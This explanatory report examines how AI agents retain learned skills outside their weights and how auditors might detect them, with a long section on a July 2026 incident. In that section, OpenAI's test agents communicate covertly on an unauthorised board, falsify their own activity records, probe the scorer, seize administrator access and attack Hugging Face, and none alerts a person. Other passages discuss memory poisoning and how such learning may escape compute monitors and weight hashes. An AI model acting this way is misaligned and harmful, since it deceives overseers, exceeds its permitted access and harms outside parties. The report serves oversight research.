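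One task was to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With a lesson that pointed it to the full purchase history, it found the right date.

The main test, WebArena, has 684 tasks on shopping, administration, coding and discussion websites. The lessons raised the success rates of three models, all of which are now old: Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On a test of fixing software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4.

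On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded at 49.7% when it had lessons from both successes and failures, and 46.5% when it had lessons from successes alone, a difference of about six tasks. Only 73% of the model's judgements of its own success were correct, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang's team simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. The agent's success rate fell from 49.7% to 44.4% when its prompt included lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one.

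After all 684 tasks, the store would hold at most 2,052 lessons. At 100 words each, the lessons would come to a little over a megabyte of text. The store also keeps a record of every attempt, which takes up more space.

Judging each attempt and writing the lessons, which made up the learning itself, took about 3,700 tokens per task. Because the agent also finished in fewer steps, its total use rose by only 4%, from 50,800 tokens per task to 53,100. For a model with 8 billion parameters, judging and writing for all 684 tasks would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than half the compute for the freight company's adapter. To detect this learning from compute use, a cloud host would have to notice a 4% increase in ordinary inference.

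*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the lessons in one document, called a playbook, and includes it in every prompt. One copy of the model attempts the tasks, another identifies what went right or wrong, and a third turns these findings into short numbered entries. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has a count of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful.

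The numbered entries prevent a failure that Zhang's team saw in an earlier system, in which the model rewrote all its notes after every step. At one point the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated email, file and other applications, the playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score reached 57.2% when the model learned only from whether its code ran properly, without seeing correct answers. In a run that went through 90 practice tasks once, prompts averaged 24,900 tokens with the playbook and 11,300 without it, so the playbook was about 13,600 tokens, or some 50 kilobytes.

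On the easier part of AppWorld, DeepSeek's model improved by 17 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with a playbook it had written itself, improved by only about six. Good feedback also mattered, as it did for the mathematics lessons. DeepSeek's score fell by 3.4 points on a financial labelling test where the model had to learn during the test without correct answers.

### Practising on old records

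An agent can also use its records to improve how it searches for solutions. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that looks for better programs, such as faster code for GPUs, over many attempts. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The attempts form a tree, because each starts afresh or continues from an earlier one. A piece of code called the exploration policy determines which branches to extend, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop.

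After a search, the system keeps the whole tree, including the score and files from each attempt. It can then test a different policy without repeating the attempts, by letting the policy choose branches in the stored tree and showing it the recorded scores. An AI agent rewrites the policy several times, tests each version on all the stored trees and uses the best one for the next real search. Only the policy code changes, and the models stay frozen.

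A good policy finds good solutions in few attempts. Suppose the tree contains B attempts, and the policy reaches a fraction aⱼ of the best recorded score after nⱼ attempts. Starting from a₀ = 0, the main part of its score is

(1/B) × Σ (aⱼ − aⱼ₋₁)(B − nⱼ)

If the tree has 100 attempts and the policy reaches 80% of the best score after 20 attempts and 100% after 50, the policy's score is (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50) / 100, or 0.74. A policy that finds nothing useful until the hundredth attempt scores zero. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for making attempts one after another when they could run in parallel.

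Zheng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write GPU code for four tasks, and compared their system with a version whose policy never changed. On two tasks, the system produced equally fast code with 1.79 and 2.43 times fewer attempts. On the other two, its code ran 1.44 and 2.09 times as fast after a similar number of attempts. The paper also reports up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent, but that comparison is with a different system, so it is weaker evidence for the value of replaying old searches. Another experiment raised an agent's score on a test of command-line work by more than eight points, but it had no fixed-policy comparison because a second full search would have cost an estimated $100,000 or more.

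The stored trees contain only attempts the system has already made, so they can't show whether a policy would do well on unexplored branches. The new policy is guaranteed to match the old one only on past searches.

The trees probably take far more space than a folder of notes, because each attempt comes with a snapshot of its files. But testing a policy on them mostly means looking up old scores, which needs hardly any AI computation. The agent that rewrites the policy uses a model, though far less than a new search would.

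Companies have begun to sell simpler versions of these ideas. According to Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service analyses records of an agent's work and turns successful patterns into procedures, including when to use them and what to check. Microsoft's own figures show an improvement of about 5% on two tests, which is at the low end of what the research systems achieved. OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps memory files between sessions, as Claude Code does.

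### A small file in the operator's hands

These stores are tiny compared with a set of weights. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports learned contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The freight company's adapter takes up 90 megabytes, while the longest of these contexts would be about 350 kilobytes of text, small enough for an employee to email to a competitor.

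Like GEPA's prompts, the store would also work with a different model, though it may lose some of its benefit. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* finds that contexts work less well when they move from a strong model to a weak one, but its own contexts lose 4 to 7% less than those from earlier methods. Notes might become more useful when moved to a stronger model, so an operator who upgrades the model could get a more capable agent without editing the notes.

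Deleting a skill is also easier when it is in a file than when it is in the model's weights, where nobody can simply find and delete the numbers for one lesson. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone can remove a single playbook entry if it is wrong, out of date or contains private information. But ReasoningBank keeps the record of each attempt next to the lessons from it, so if the operator deletes only a lesson, the model could write it again from the record.

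Deletion can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who opened the notes just after the rewrite in Zhang's example would have found 122 tokens, with little sign of the 18,282 there one step earlier. Auditors need old versions of the store as well as the current one to establish what an agent had stored on a particular day.

The operator or user normally holds the store, and inspecting the weights won't reveal it. How much of it appears in the developer's logs depends on how the agent retrieves the notes. One request from an agent with a playbook contains the whole playbook. One request from a ReasoningBank agent contains at most three lessons, and Voyager sent GPT-4 five programs at a time. The developer would have to piece together either of these last two stores from many requests by the same customer.

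### What the notes leave out

Anyone can read these notes, but reading them isn't enough to tell what the agent can do with them. With the same library and the same model, AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 attempts and Voyager in all 12. The difference was in the software around the model, so no one could have predicted it just by reading the programs in the library.

The model matters just as much. Zhou and colleagues compare an agent's memory to a shopping list, which replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it, without improving the shopper's memory. The list is useful because the shopper already knows how to find a shop, choose between brands and pay, none of which is written down. Similarly, a strong model could handle a whole shipment with only the freight agent's note that the port code goes before the date, but a weaker model might read the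 same note and still get the booking wrong.

Lessons can also be too general to tell an auditor much. Ouyang's team told the model to write advice that would apply beyond a particular website or question. Such lessons are more useful for new tasks, but an auditor would find sensible tips about checking the full history or using the search filters, and could not tell from them that the agent now completes 49% of its tasks instead of 41%.

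An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate an agent because its notes are long and impressive. Such notes may add nothing, like the well-written skills from the wrong physics puzzle, or may even make the agent perform worse, as the extra lessons did in ReasoningBank. The notes show what the agent has recorded, but someone has to run it with the notes, the model and the surrounding software together to find out what it can do.

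### A memo or a memory?

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent with a growing store of notes isn't learning in the full sense. They compare the store to a diary, whose lessons are available only when someone looks them up, unlike lessons a person has absorbed. In what they call the frozen novice problem, an agent may save thousands of lessons, but it starts every session with the same weights, and without the notes it is no better than on its first day.

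Xu's team supports the argument with research on physics students. Beginners group problems by visible features, such as an inclined plane, while experts group them by principles, such as conservation of energy. The team takes this as evidence that expertise means reorganising knowledge, not just storing more of it. An agent that only adds to its files doesn't reorganise the knowledge in its weights.

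Hou and colleagues define learning more broadly. Their survey counts memory and skill libraries, along with the model's parameters, as places where a system's capability accumulates. The two papers largely agree about what happens inside these systems. But Xu and colleagues focus on what the model can do without its notes, which matters to an operator who hopes to remove a skill by deleting a file. Hou's definition covers what the system can do with its notes, which matters more to anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker would keep the notes.

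One objection Xu and colleagues respond to is that context windows will become long enough to hold everything an agent needs. They accept that longer windows would help, but say the skill would still depend on the text being in the context. They also cite a finding that models with windows of 128,000 tokens effectively used only about 20,000. The financial test in Zhang's study is consistent with this, since raising the playbook's limit from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens brought no improvement, although the playbook may never have grown that long.

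Another objection is that models already learn general rules from their context, in a way that can amount to an implicit weight update. Xu's team agrees that such rules can apply well to new cases, but the implicit update disappears when the examples are removed from the context, so it isn't lasting learning by their definition.

Some researchers see raw records, written skills and trained rules as the same experience at different levels of compression, so where it is stored would not matter. Xu and colleagues reply that it still matters what remains after the file is removed. In their example, Voyager, the programs were in the library, but the ability to combine them came from GPT-4's weights.

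Xu and colleagues' distinction between memo and memory is hardest to apply to a system that learns which memories to retrieve. They count a retrieval policy as real learning if experience updates it and the changes persist, even when the language model stays frozen. By that standard, Dream-RSI's exploration policy probably counts too, yet it is readable code outside the model, much like a Voyager skill, which they classify as a memo. Their distinction therefore doesn't quite match the one between files and weights.

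The evidence is mixed on whether agents learn better from a store of notes or from weight updates. Xu's team cites one study in which agents did better when their reflections were trained into the weights than when the same reflections were kept in a store, especially on unfamiliar types of question. But other studies found that looking up documents was the better way to add new facts, or that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning gave similar results. Xu's team proposes giving the same model a store, a weight update or both, with equal compute, and testing it on new combinations of what it has learned. Each system would take the test once with its notes and once without them.

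Saved notes and skills also create a security problem, because instructions hidden in text saved from a malicious web page can affect later sessions. Suppose one page in a thousand gets such text into the store, and nobody detects or deletes it. After 1,000 pages, the chance that the store contains at least one bad entry is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real rate could be much lower for current products. Shivam describes a July 2026 study in which researchers found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex write malicious text into their own memory, although instructions already there did carry over into later sessions.

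Xu and colleagues still consider these stores the right choice for temporary, private or fast-changing information. They recommend adding a separate process that selects lasting lessons, checks where they came from and trains them into an adapter that the operator can switch off. An agent built this way would eventually turn some of its notes into a weight update, and an inspector could look for the adapter as they would for any other fine-tune.

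## The message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026

A store of notes usually serves one agent or one customer. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents built a shared store without permission, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was testing these agents, not training them, so whatever they learned from each other stayed in messages and files outside the models.

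Two reports from August 2026 give the fullest account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They and OpenAI agreed on a list of questions. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

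### A request for ideas

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days. It meant to keep them isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It realised that other agents could see the names of folders it created in the store, and it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total had passed 70,000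 messages and files.

The board also worked as external memory. An agent's working environment sometimes reset and wiped its recent history, but its messages stayed on the board, so some agents backed up their notes there. METR describes one agent that came across its own messages and did not remember sending them.

### What passed between the agents

METR's counts for July 7 to 13 show that the agents mostly exchanged information and asked questions.

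| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Software sorted the messages by their wording, mainly their opening words, so the largest category also includes greetings, thanks and status updates. The agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of short entries. If entries averaged 200 characters, the messages would come to about 14 megabytes and the files to about 200 megabytes. Together they would be larger than the freight company's adapter, but far smaller than a set of model weights.

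Some of the information was factual. Within an hour, one agent had suggested how to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed the method against a real flag. On July 10, an agent posted working login details for Hugging Face accounts. Other agents posted warnings. When one agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back, the others told everyone not to repeat it.

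The agents also shared programs, including one that falsified parts of an agent's own activity record. An agent posted a ready-to-use version on the afternoon of July 9, and at least 30 agents had used such a technique by the end of the day. At least three other agents seem to have done this earlier, but their methods didn't spread. METR isn't sure why, but one of the three probably crashed seconds later, and the other two don't appear to have posted easy-to-use code.

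Ways of working together spread too. One agent set up a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. A few hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and the practice spread. The agents also developed rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing it, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity on July 13.

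One handover closely resembled a single agent using notes from an earlier session. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same task as the agent that had started the board. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading that the first agent had already inspected one piece of code, the new agent decided not to check it again. It went on to assign work to hundreds of other agents.

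### Did the later agents do better?

The handover clearly saved the newcomer some work. METR makes the stronger claim that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on the scorer, the software that marks each attempt. OpenAI shuts an agent down after it submits its answer, so no agent can watch its own attempt being scored. Some agents therefore left small programs running to post to the board when scoring began. On July 11, one of these posts contained the start of the command that launches the scorer, and later agents used it to target their own experiments more precisely. An agent working alone could not have used this result, because it would have been shut down before the result arrived.

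METR's claim about the other milestones is a judgement, and METR accepts that it would need more experiments to know how hard those milestones were. It also had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the agents still had no general way to deceive the scorer.

The board also helped a mistaken belief persist. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, the full records of their work, and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so an agent could have submitted the flag on the first night and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check. METR didn't investigate what most of them finally submitted, so it can't determine whether the board raised or lowered their scores.

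According to METR, this mistaken belief was also the main reason the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for the answers themselves, as does Fortune (2026) in its account of Hugging Face's July report. The two motives are hard to separate. In 100 transcripts of agents that joined at the busiest time, METR's software detected interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89.

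### Shared facts or new skills?

Neither METR nor OpenAI separates the skills that agents gained from the facts they shared. Wang's team measured what Voyager's library contributed by running the agent without it, but METR did not compare agents with and without the board. METR also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

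Comparing the agents that found the board with those that didn't would be misleading, because the two groups would probably have behaved differently even without it. The agents that found it tended to have impossible tasks, and OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. A fairer test would give the same model the same tasks with an empty board, a full board, and a full board without the login details. This should be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind the other 5% of the agents.

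Login details are facts that are useful only while they work. When Hugging Face revoked them on July 13, the group immediately lost that part of its new capability, and according to the reports, some of the remaining agents noted that their login details had stopped working. The falsification program is closer to a skill. Several agents reproduced it from the posted code, and at least one extended it, which takes more understanding than copying. But that understanding may have come from their training, in which case the board only gave them a good starting point.

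Agents based on a different model could also use the stored material. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents based on another internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

### A habit that survived deletion

OpenAI's agents had used an earlier message board since May, leaving each other notes in the software store during training. On July 6, after a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased every message on that board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next evening there were two new boards.

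Deleting the messages therefore removed the shared facts but not the tendency to look for other agents and write to them. OpenAI traces this tendency to the weights. When it reviewed past training, it found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels and that training had reinforced the behaviour. In one training run for the main model, unauthorised communication stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents share work through an official tool.

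This explanation is plausible, though OpenAI hasn't tested it by training a similar model without the teamwork. A capable model might also come up with the idea by itself when it is stuck and can see signs of other agents. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier.

The incident involved two kinds of learning. The agents probably had a habit of sharing that was stored in their weights, and they put what they shared on the message board. An inspector who compared the weights from before and after the July tests would have found no change.

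The computing would also have looked ordinary. OpenAI withheld the figures, but suppose that 1,200 agents each processed 5 million tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is

2 × 10¹¹ × (1,200 × 5 × 10⁶) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

not counting attention. All of it would be inference, and the tests would have used much of it even if the agents had never communicated.

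### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI gives most of the dates in this table, and METR confirms when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier board | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
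| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic made the store unavailable, and staff found signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the store, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems | Staff linked it to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face |
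| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, stopped the tests and disabled the board |

Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own. When OpenAI got in touch on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the login details that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had also recorded the address of OpenAI's software store during its investigation, so each company held part of the evidence.

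### The records and why nobody acted on them

OpenAI held the two most important sets of records: the board, which it copied on July 20, and the transcripts, which include each agent's written reasoning. METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts and could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them. It relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the attack.

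OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and METR could not draw firm conclusions from them. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the entries METR found were small, obvious tests. METR also can't rule out that agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it, because some agents had administrator access by then.

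These records didn't prompt earlier action, partly because the warnings didn't reach the right people. The staff who answered the June alert recognised the message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the board existed or that it was important. The July repairs closed particular security holes, but the same kind of agents went back to the same kind of test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

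Reading everything would also have been a huge job. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI to analyse them. It had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR isn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

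But a quick look at the store might have raised suspicion. By July 20, the part that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. METR estimates from a sample that over 90% of the rest came from agents trying to cheat on security tests, and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use.

Some automatic checks might have worked too. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It later applied one of those safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions, to some of the agents' records. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is OpenAI's own and comes from cases it already knew were dangerous.

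The agents could read the board as it grew, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

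## Learning stored in a trained cache, or in weights updated during use

The messages on OpenAI's board were text, which METR could read. A model can also store what it has learned outside its weights as numbers in a key-value cache, which it normally fills by reading its prompt. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained such a cache to improve a model's reasoning without changing any of its weights.

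### Training the cache instead of the model

Their technique, prefix tuning, dates from 2021. In each layer, it puts *m* extra pairs of keys and values in front of those from the prompt. The output of attention for token *i* is then a weighted average of both sets of values:

yᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖpₖ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where the p's are the extra values, the v's come from the prompt, and the α's are the attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

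The extra key-value pairs start as random numbers or, with better results, as values computed from real text. The training software runs the model on worked examples, measures how low a probability the model assigned to each correct next token, and passes the error back through the frozen layers to calculate how each extra key and value should change. It adjusts only those keys and values. A prefix made from example text would be ordinary in-context learning without these adjustments, which can produce keys and values that no text would.

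As with LoRA, freezing the weights reduces the compute to about 4N FLOP per token. Training a prefix on the freight company's 3 million tokens of bookings would again take about 10¹⁷ FLOP and four minutes. A prefix of 512 pairs per layer for its 8-billion-parameter model would take up 67 megabytes, a little less than the adapter.

### Scores and costs

Gupta's team trained prefixes for two models, using about 400,000 mathematics problems with written solutions for LLaMA-2 and longer pieces of reasoning for Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the results with those from LoRA, full fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt.

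Qwen with a trained prefix scored 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. This was the best result of any method. Gupta and colleagues report it as about 11% above full fine-tuning, which means eight more correct answers if the figure is relative and 22 if it is in percentage points. No method improved the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score stayed at about 13% with the prefix and fell to about 10% after weight updates, a difference of one problem in 30. The researchers suspect that their training examples, which they limited to 4,096 tokens, were too short for competition mathematics.

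On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt full of examples and used 90% less compute to answer, because the model no longer had to read the examples. It reached a score of 50% with 59% less training data and 46% fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

The 90% saving does not count training. Assuming 300 tokens per problem, which is a guess, three passes through all 400,000 problems take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the freight company's adapter. The comparison with LoRA may also be unfair, because the team used the same learning rate for every method on the mathematics data, and LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning.

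Gupta and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer the prefix. LoRA changes a token's value by multiplying the token's representation by a low-rank matrix, so in one attention layer it can add at most min(*t*, *r*) new directions to the values, where *t* is the number of independent directions in the prompt and *r* is the adapter's rank. A prefix of *m* trained pairs can add up to *m*. In their example, all the prompt's tokens lie on one line, and the layer has to sort them into two classes with outputs at right angles. LoRA fails at any rank, but a prefix with two trained pairs is enough. The proof covers only a single attention layer, though, and a real adapter can also change the rest of the network.

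### A new skill with the same weight hash

A chip that trains a prefix runs backward passes, so a monitor may well classify the work as training, though neither of the chip studies tested prefix tuning. The signal could be weak, because the clearest sign in Gargiulo and Kulp's power traces was the step that writes new weights, and for a prefix that step would write about 34 million numbers instead of 8 billion. Once the prefix is in use, the chip does only inference.

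As with a separate adapter, the hash of the model's weights would stay the same. The trained prefix could be harder to find and hash than an adapter, because a busy server's memory is full of ordinary caches that differ with every prompt. vLLM, a common program for running language models, did not support prefix tuning when Gupta's team did the work, so an operator might need to modify the server's software. An inspector who reviewed that software might notice the change.

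An auditor can't read the prefix as text, as they could a list of lessons. They might still be able to tell it apart from an ordinary cache, because typically 70 to 90% of the trained values' strength lay in directions that the model hardly used for normal text. Gupta and colleagues measured this to explain why the method works, so an auditor would have to check whether the measurement can also identify trained prefixes. To learn what skill the prefix holds, the auditor could compare the model's activations with and without it, as Minder's team did for fine-tunes.

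### Weights that change while the model reads

The developer trains a prefix in advance, and it stays fixed in use. Test-time training does the reverse and changes some of the weights while the model is working. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that reads in batches of about 1,000 tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch it corrects itself:

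W(new) = W(old) − η × (average gradient of the errors in the batch)

where η sets the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 small updates. They affect only one type of layer, in the last quarter of the network. Attention covers just the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can use anything earlier only through its updated weights.

In a small trial, updating the weights during use hardly helped a model with ordinary training. Tandon's team therefore made the updates part of training. The model updates its weights on each training text, and training adjusts the starting weights to reduce the errors that remain after those updates.

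A 3-billion-parameter version predicted the text of books slightly better than a model with full attention, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. That matches the share of the text its attention could still cover, and its scores on shorter texts follow the same pattern. The updated weights apparently kept the general content of a text but almost none of its exact details, so a model like this would probably fail to recall something like a booking reference.

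Since the backward pass goes through only a quarter of the network, reading takes at most about 3N FLOP per token, compared with 2N for ordinary reading and 6N for full training. Measurements of chip activity might therefore fall between those for training and inference. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes full gradients through every adapted layer as too computationally demanding during use, and updates that need less computation might look even less like training. Tandon and colleagues start each new text from the original weights. Unless an operator saves the updated weights, the hash of the file on disk stays the same, and an inspector would have to detect the change in the chip's memory.

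### A model that writes its own lessons

A model can produce its own training data for lasting changes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called SEAL. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it, and the software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

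The team also trained the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the team tested each list by training three copies of the model on it. They then trained the model to write lists more like the best one for each passage. One round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two H100s, and the team did two rounds.

| What Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
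|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The text alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The text and its own lists, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The text and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The text and its own lists, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw text achieved almost nothing, so the rewriting matters. But even at its best, the model got more than half the questions wrong, and Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model understands them well when they are in its prompt. In a second experiment, on eight visual puzzles, the model chose its own training settings and succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before practice. The team had selected these puzzles because the model could solve them all with settings chosen by people.

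If one such update uses 500 tokens repeated ten times, which is a guess, it takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 1/700 of the compute for the freight company's adapter. Each update took 30 to 45 seconds, including loading and testing, which is roughly as long as one window for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The list is readable text, so if the operator keeps it, an auditor can see what the model was meant to learn.

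A model may be able to change its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Fan, Liu and colleagues, who gave a 27-billion-parameter model its own weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and a place to run code, with the training tools switched off. The model's best edit raised its score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, that edit weakened an internal direction that distinguished finished answers from ones that ran out of tokens. The model may therefore have learned to finish in time more than it learned any mathematics. Three smaller versions made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody had replicated the result by late November 2026. If the result holds up, this method differs from training a cache in that it changes the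 weight file and the chips do only inference.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Repeated weight updates can cause catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse but didn't collapse. Gupta's team found that full fine-tuning on mathematics substantially lowered LLaMA-2's scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. If a prefix or an adapter causes this kind of damage, an operator can undo it by removing the prefix or adapter. Gupta's team did not report the model's scores on those tests with the prefix loaded.

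Training a model on a series of new tasks can also erode its safety behaviour and its ability to follow instructions. Hou and colleagues report this in their survey, citing results on a benchmark called TRACE. They also cite Luo and colleagues, who found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Not all of the loss is permanent, though. Zheng and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that some of it was only in how the model applied its knowledge, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented it.

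The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training material with the new. Ibrahim and colleagues used replay and a suitable learning rate to train models of up to 10 billion parameters on new collections of text, with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. A developer that no longer has the old data can have the model generate a substitute before the update. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced forgetting in Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters. It also warns that average accuracy can hide forgetting, so testers who check only the overall score might miss the loss of a single ability.

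New knowledge can also go into new weights. Tandon's team put a second, fixed layer beside each layer that changes during use. In October 2026, Google researchers described a model with a "sleep" phase, when it moves what it has recently learned into unused parts of the network and then trains on data it has generated. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google had not put the method into a product.

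### Products in late 2026

As far as public accounts show, no widely used product kept a separate set of weights for each user and updated it during use. Claude's memories of a user, for example, are stored outside the model. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini, but someone has to decide to train them.

Among popular products, Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, comes closest to updating weights during use. It trains its Composer model on users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours, a practice Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. The company pools the training signals, so everyone gets the same new weights, and the training happens outside the running product. At full speed, this would produce more than 30 versions a week, each with its own hash, and an inspector's record of the approved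 file would be out of date within five hours.

According to Inc. Russia, the 18-person start-up Trajectory runs a platform that collects feedback from a customer's own application and automatically retrains the customer's copy of an open model. Its clients include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The founders say people stay in control of the training. Each customer could end up with weights that no outside tester has seen, though the service is specialised rather than mass-market.

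### Would a longer context do instead?

Some people in the field think models don't need to update their weights during use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disagrees, sets out their case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They argue that a new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model could hold six months of experience in its context window if windows keep growing. They also argue that although models learn very inefficiently in training, the developer pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and that models are getting better at learning within a session. The writer Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, Transformer reports, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could transform the world without solving the problem of learning on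 the job.

Patel mainly objects that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. Storing learning in weights compresses experience, which he thinks helps a model generalise. Many skills, such as building a business or winning an election, are also hard to practise in a simulator, so a model has to learn them from scarce real experience. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a developer's compute goes on serving users, and the model learns nothing from serving them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, also sees the lack of continual learning as a serious obstacle.

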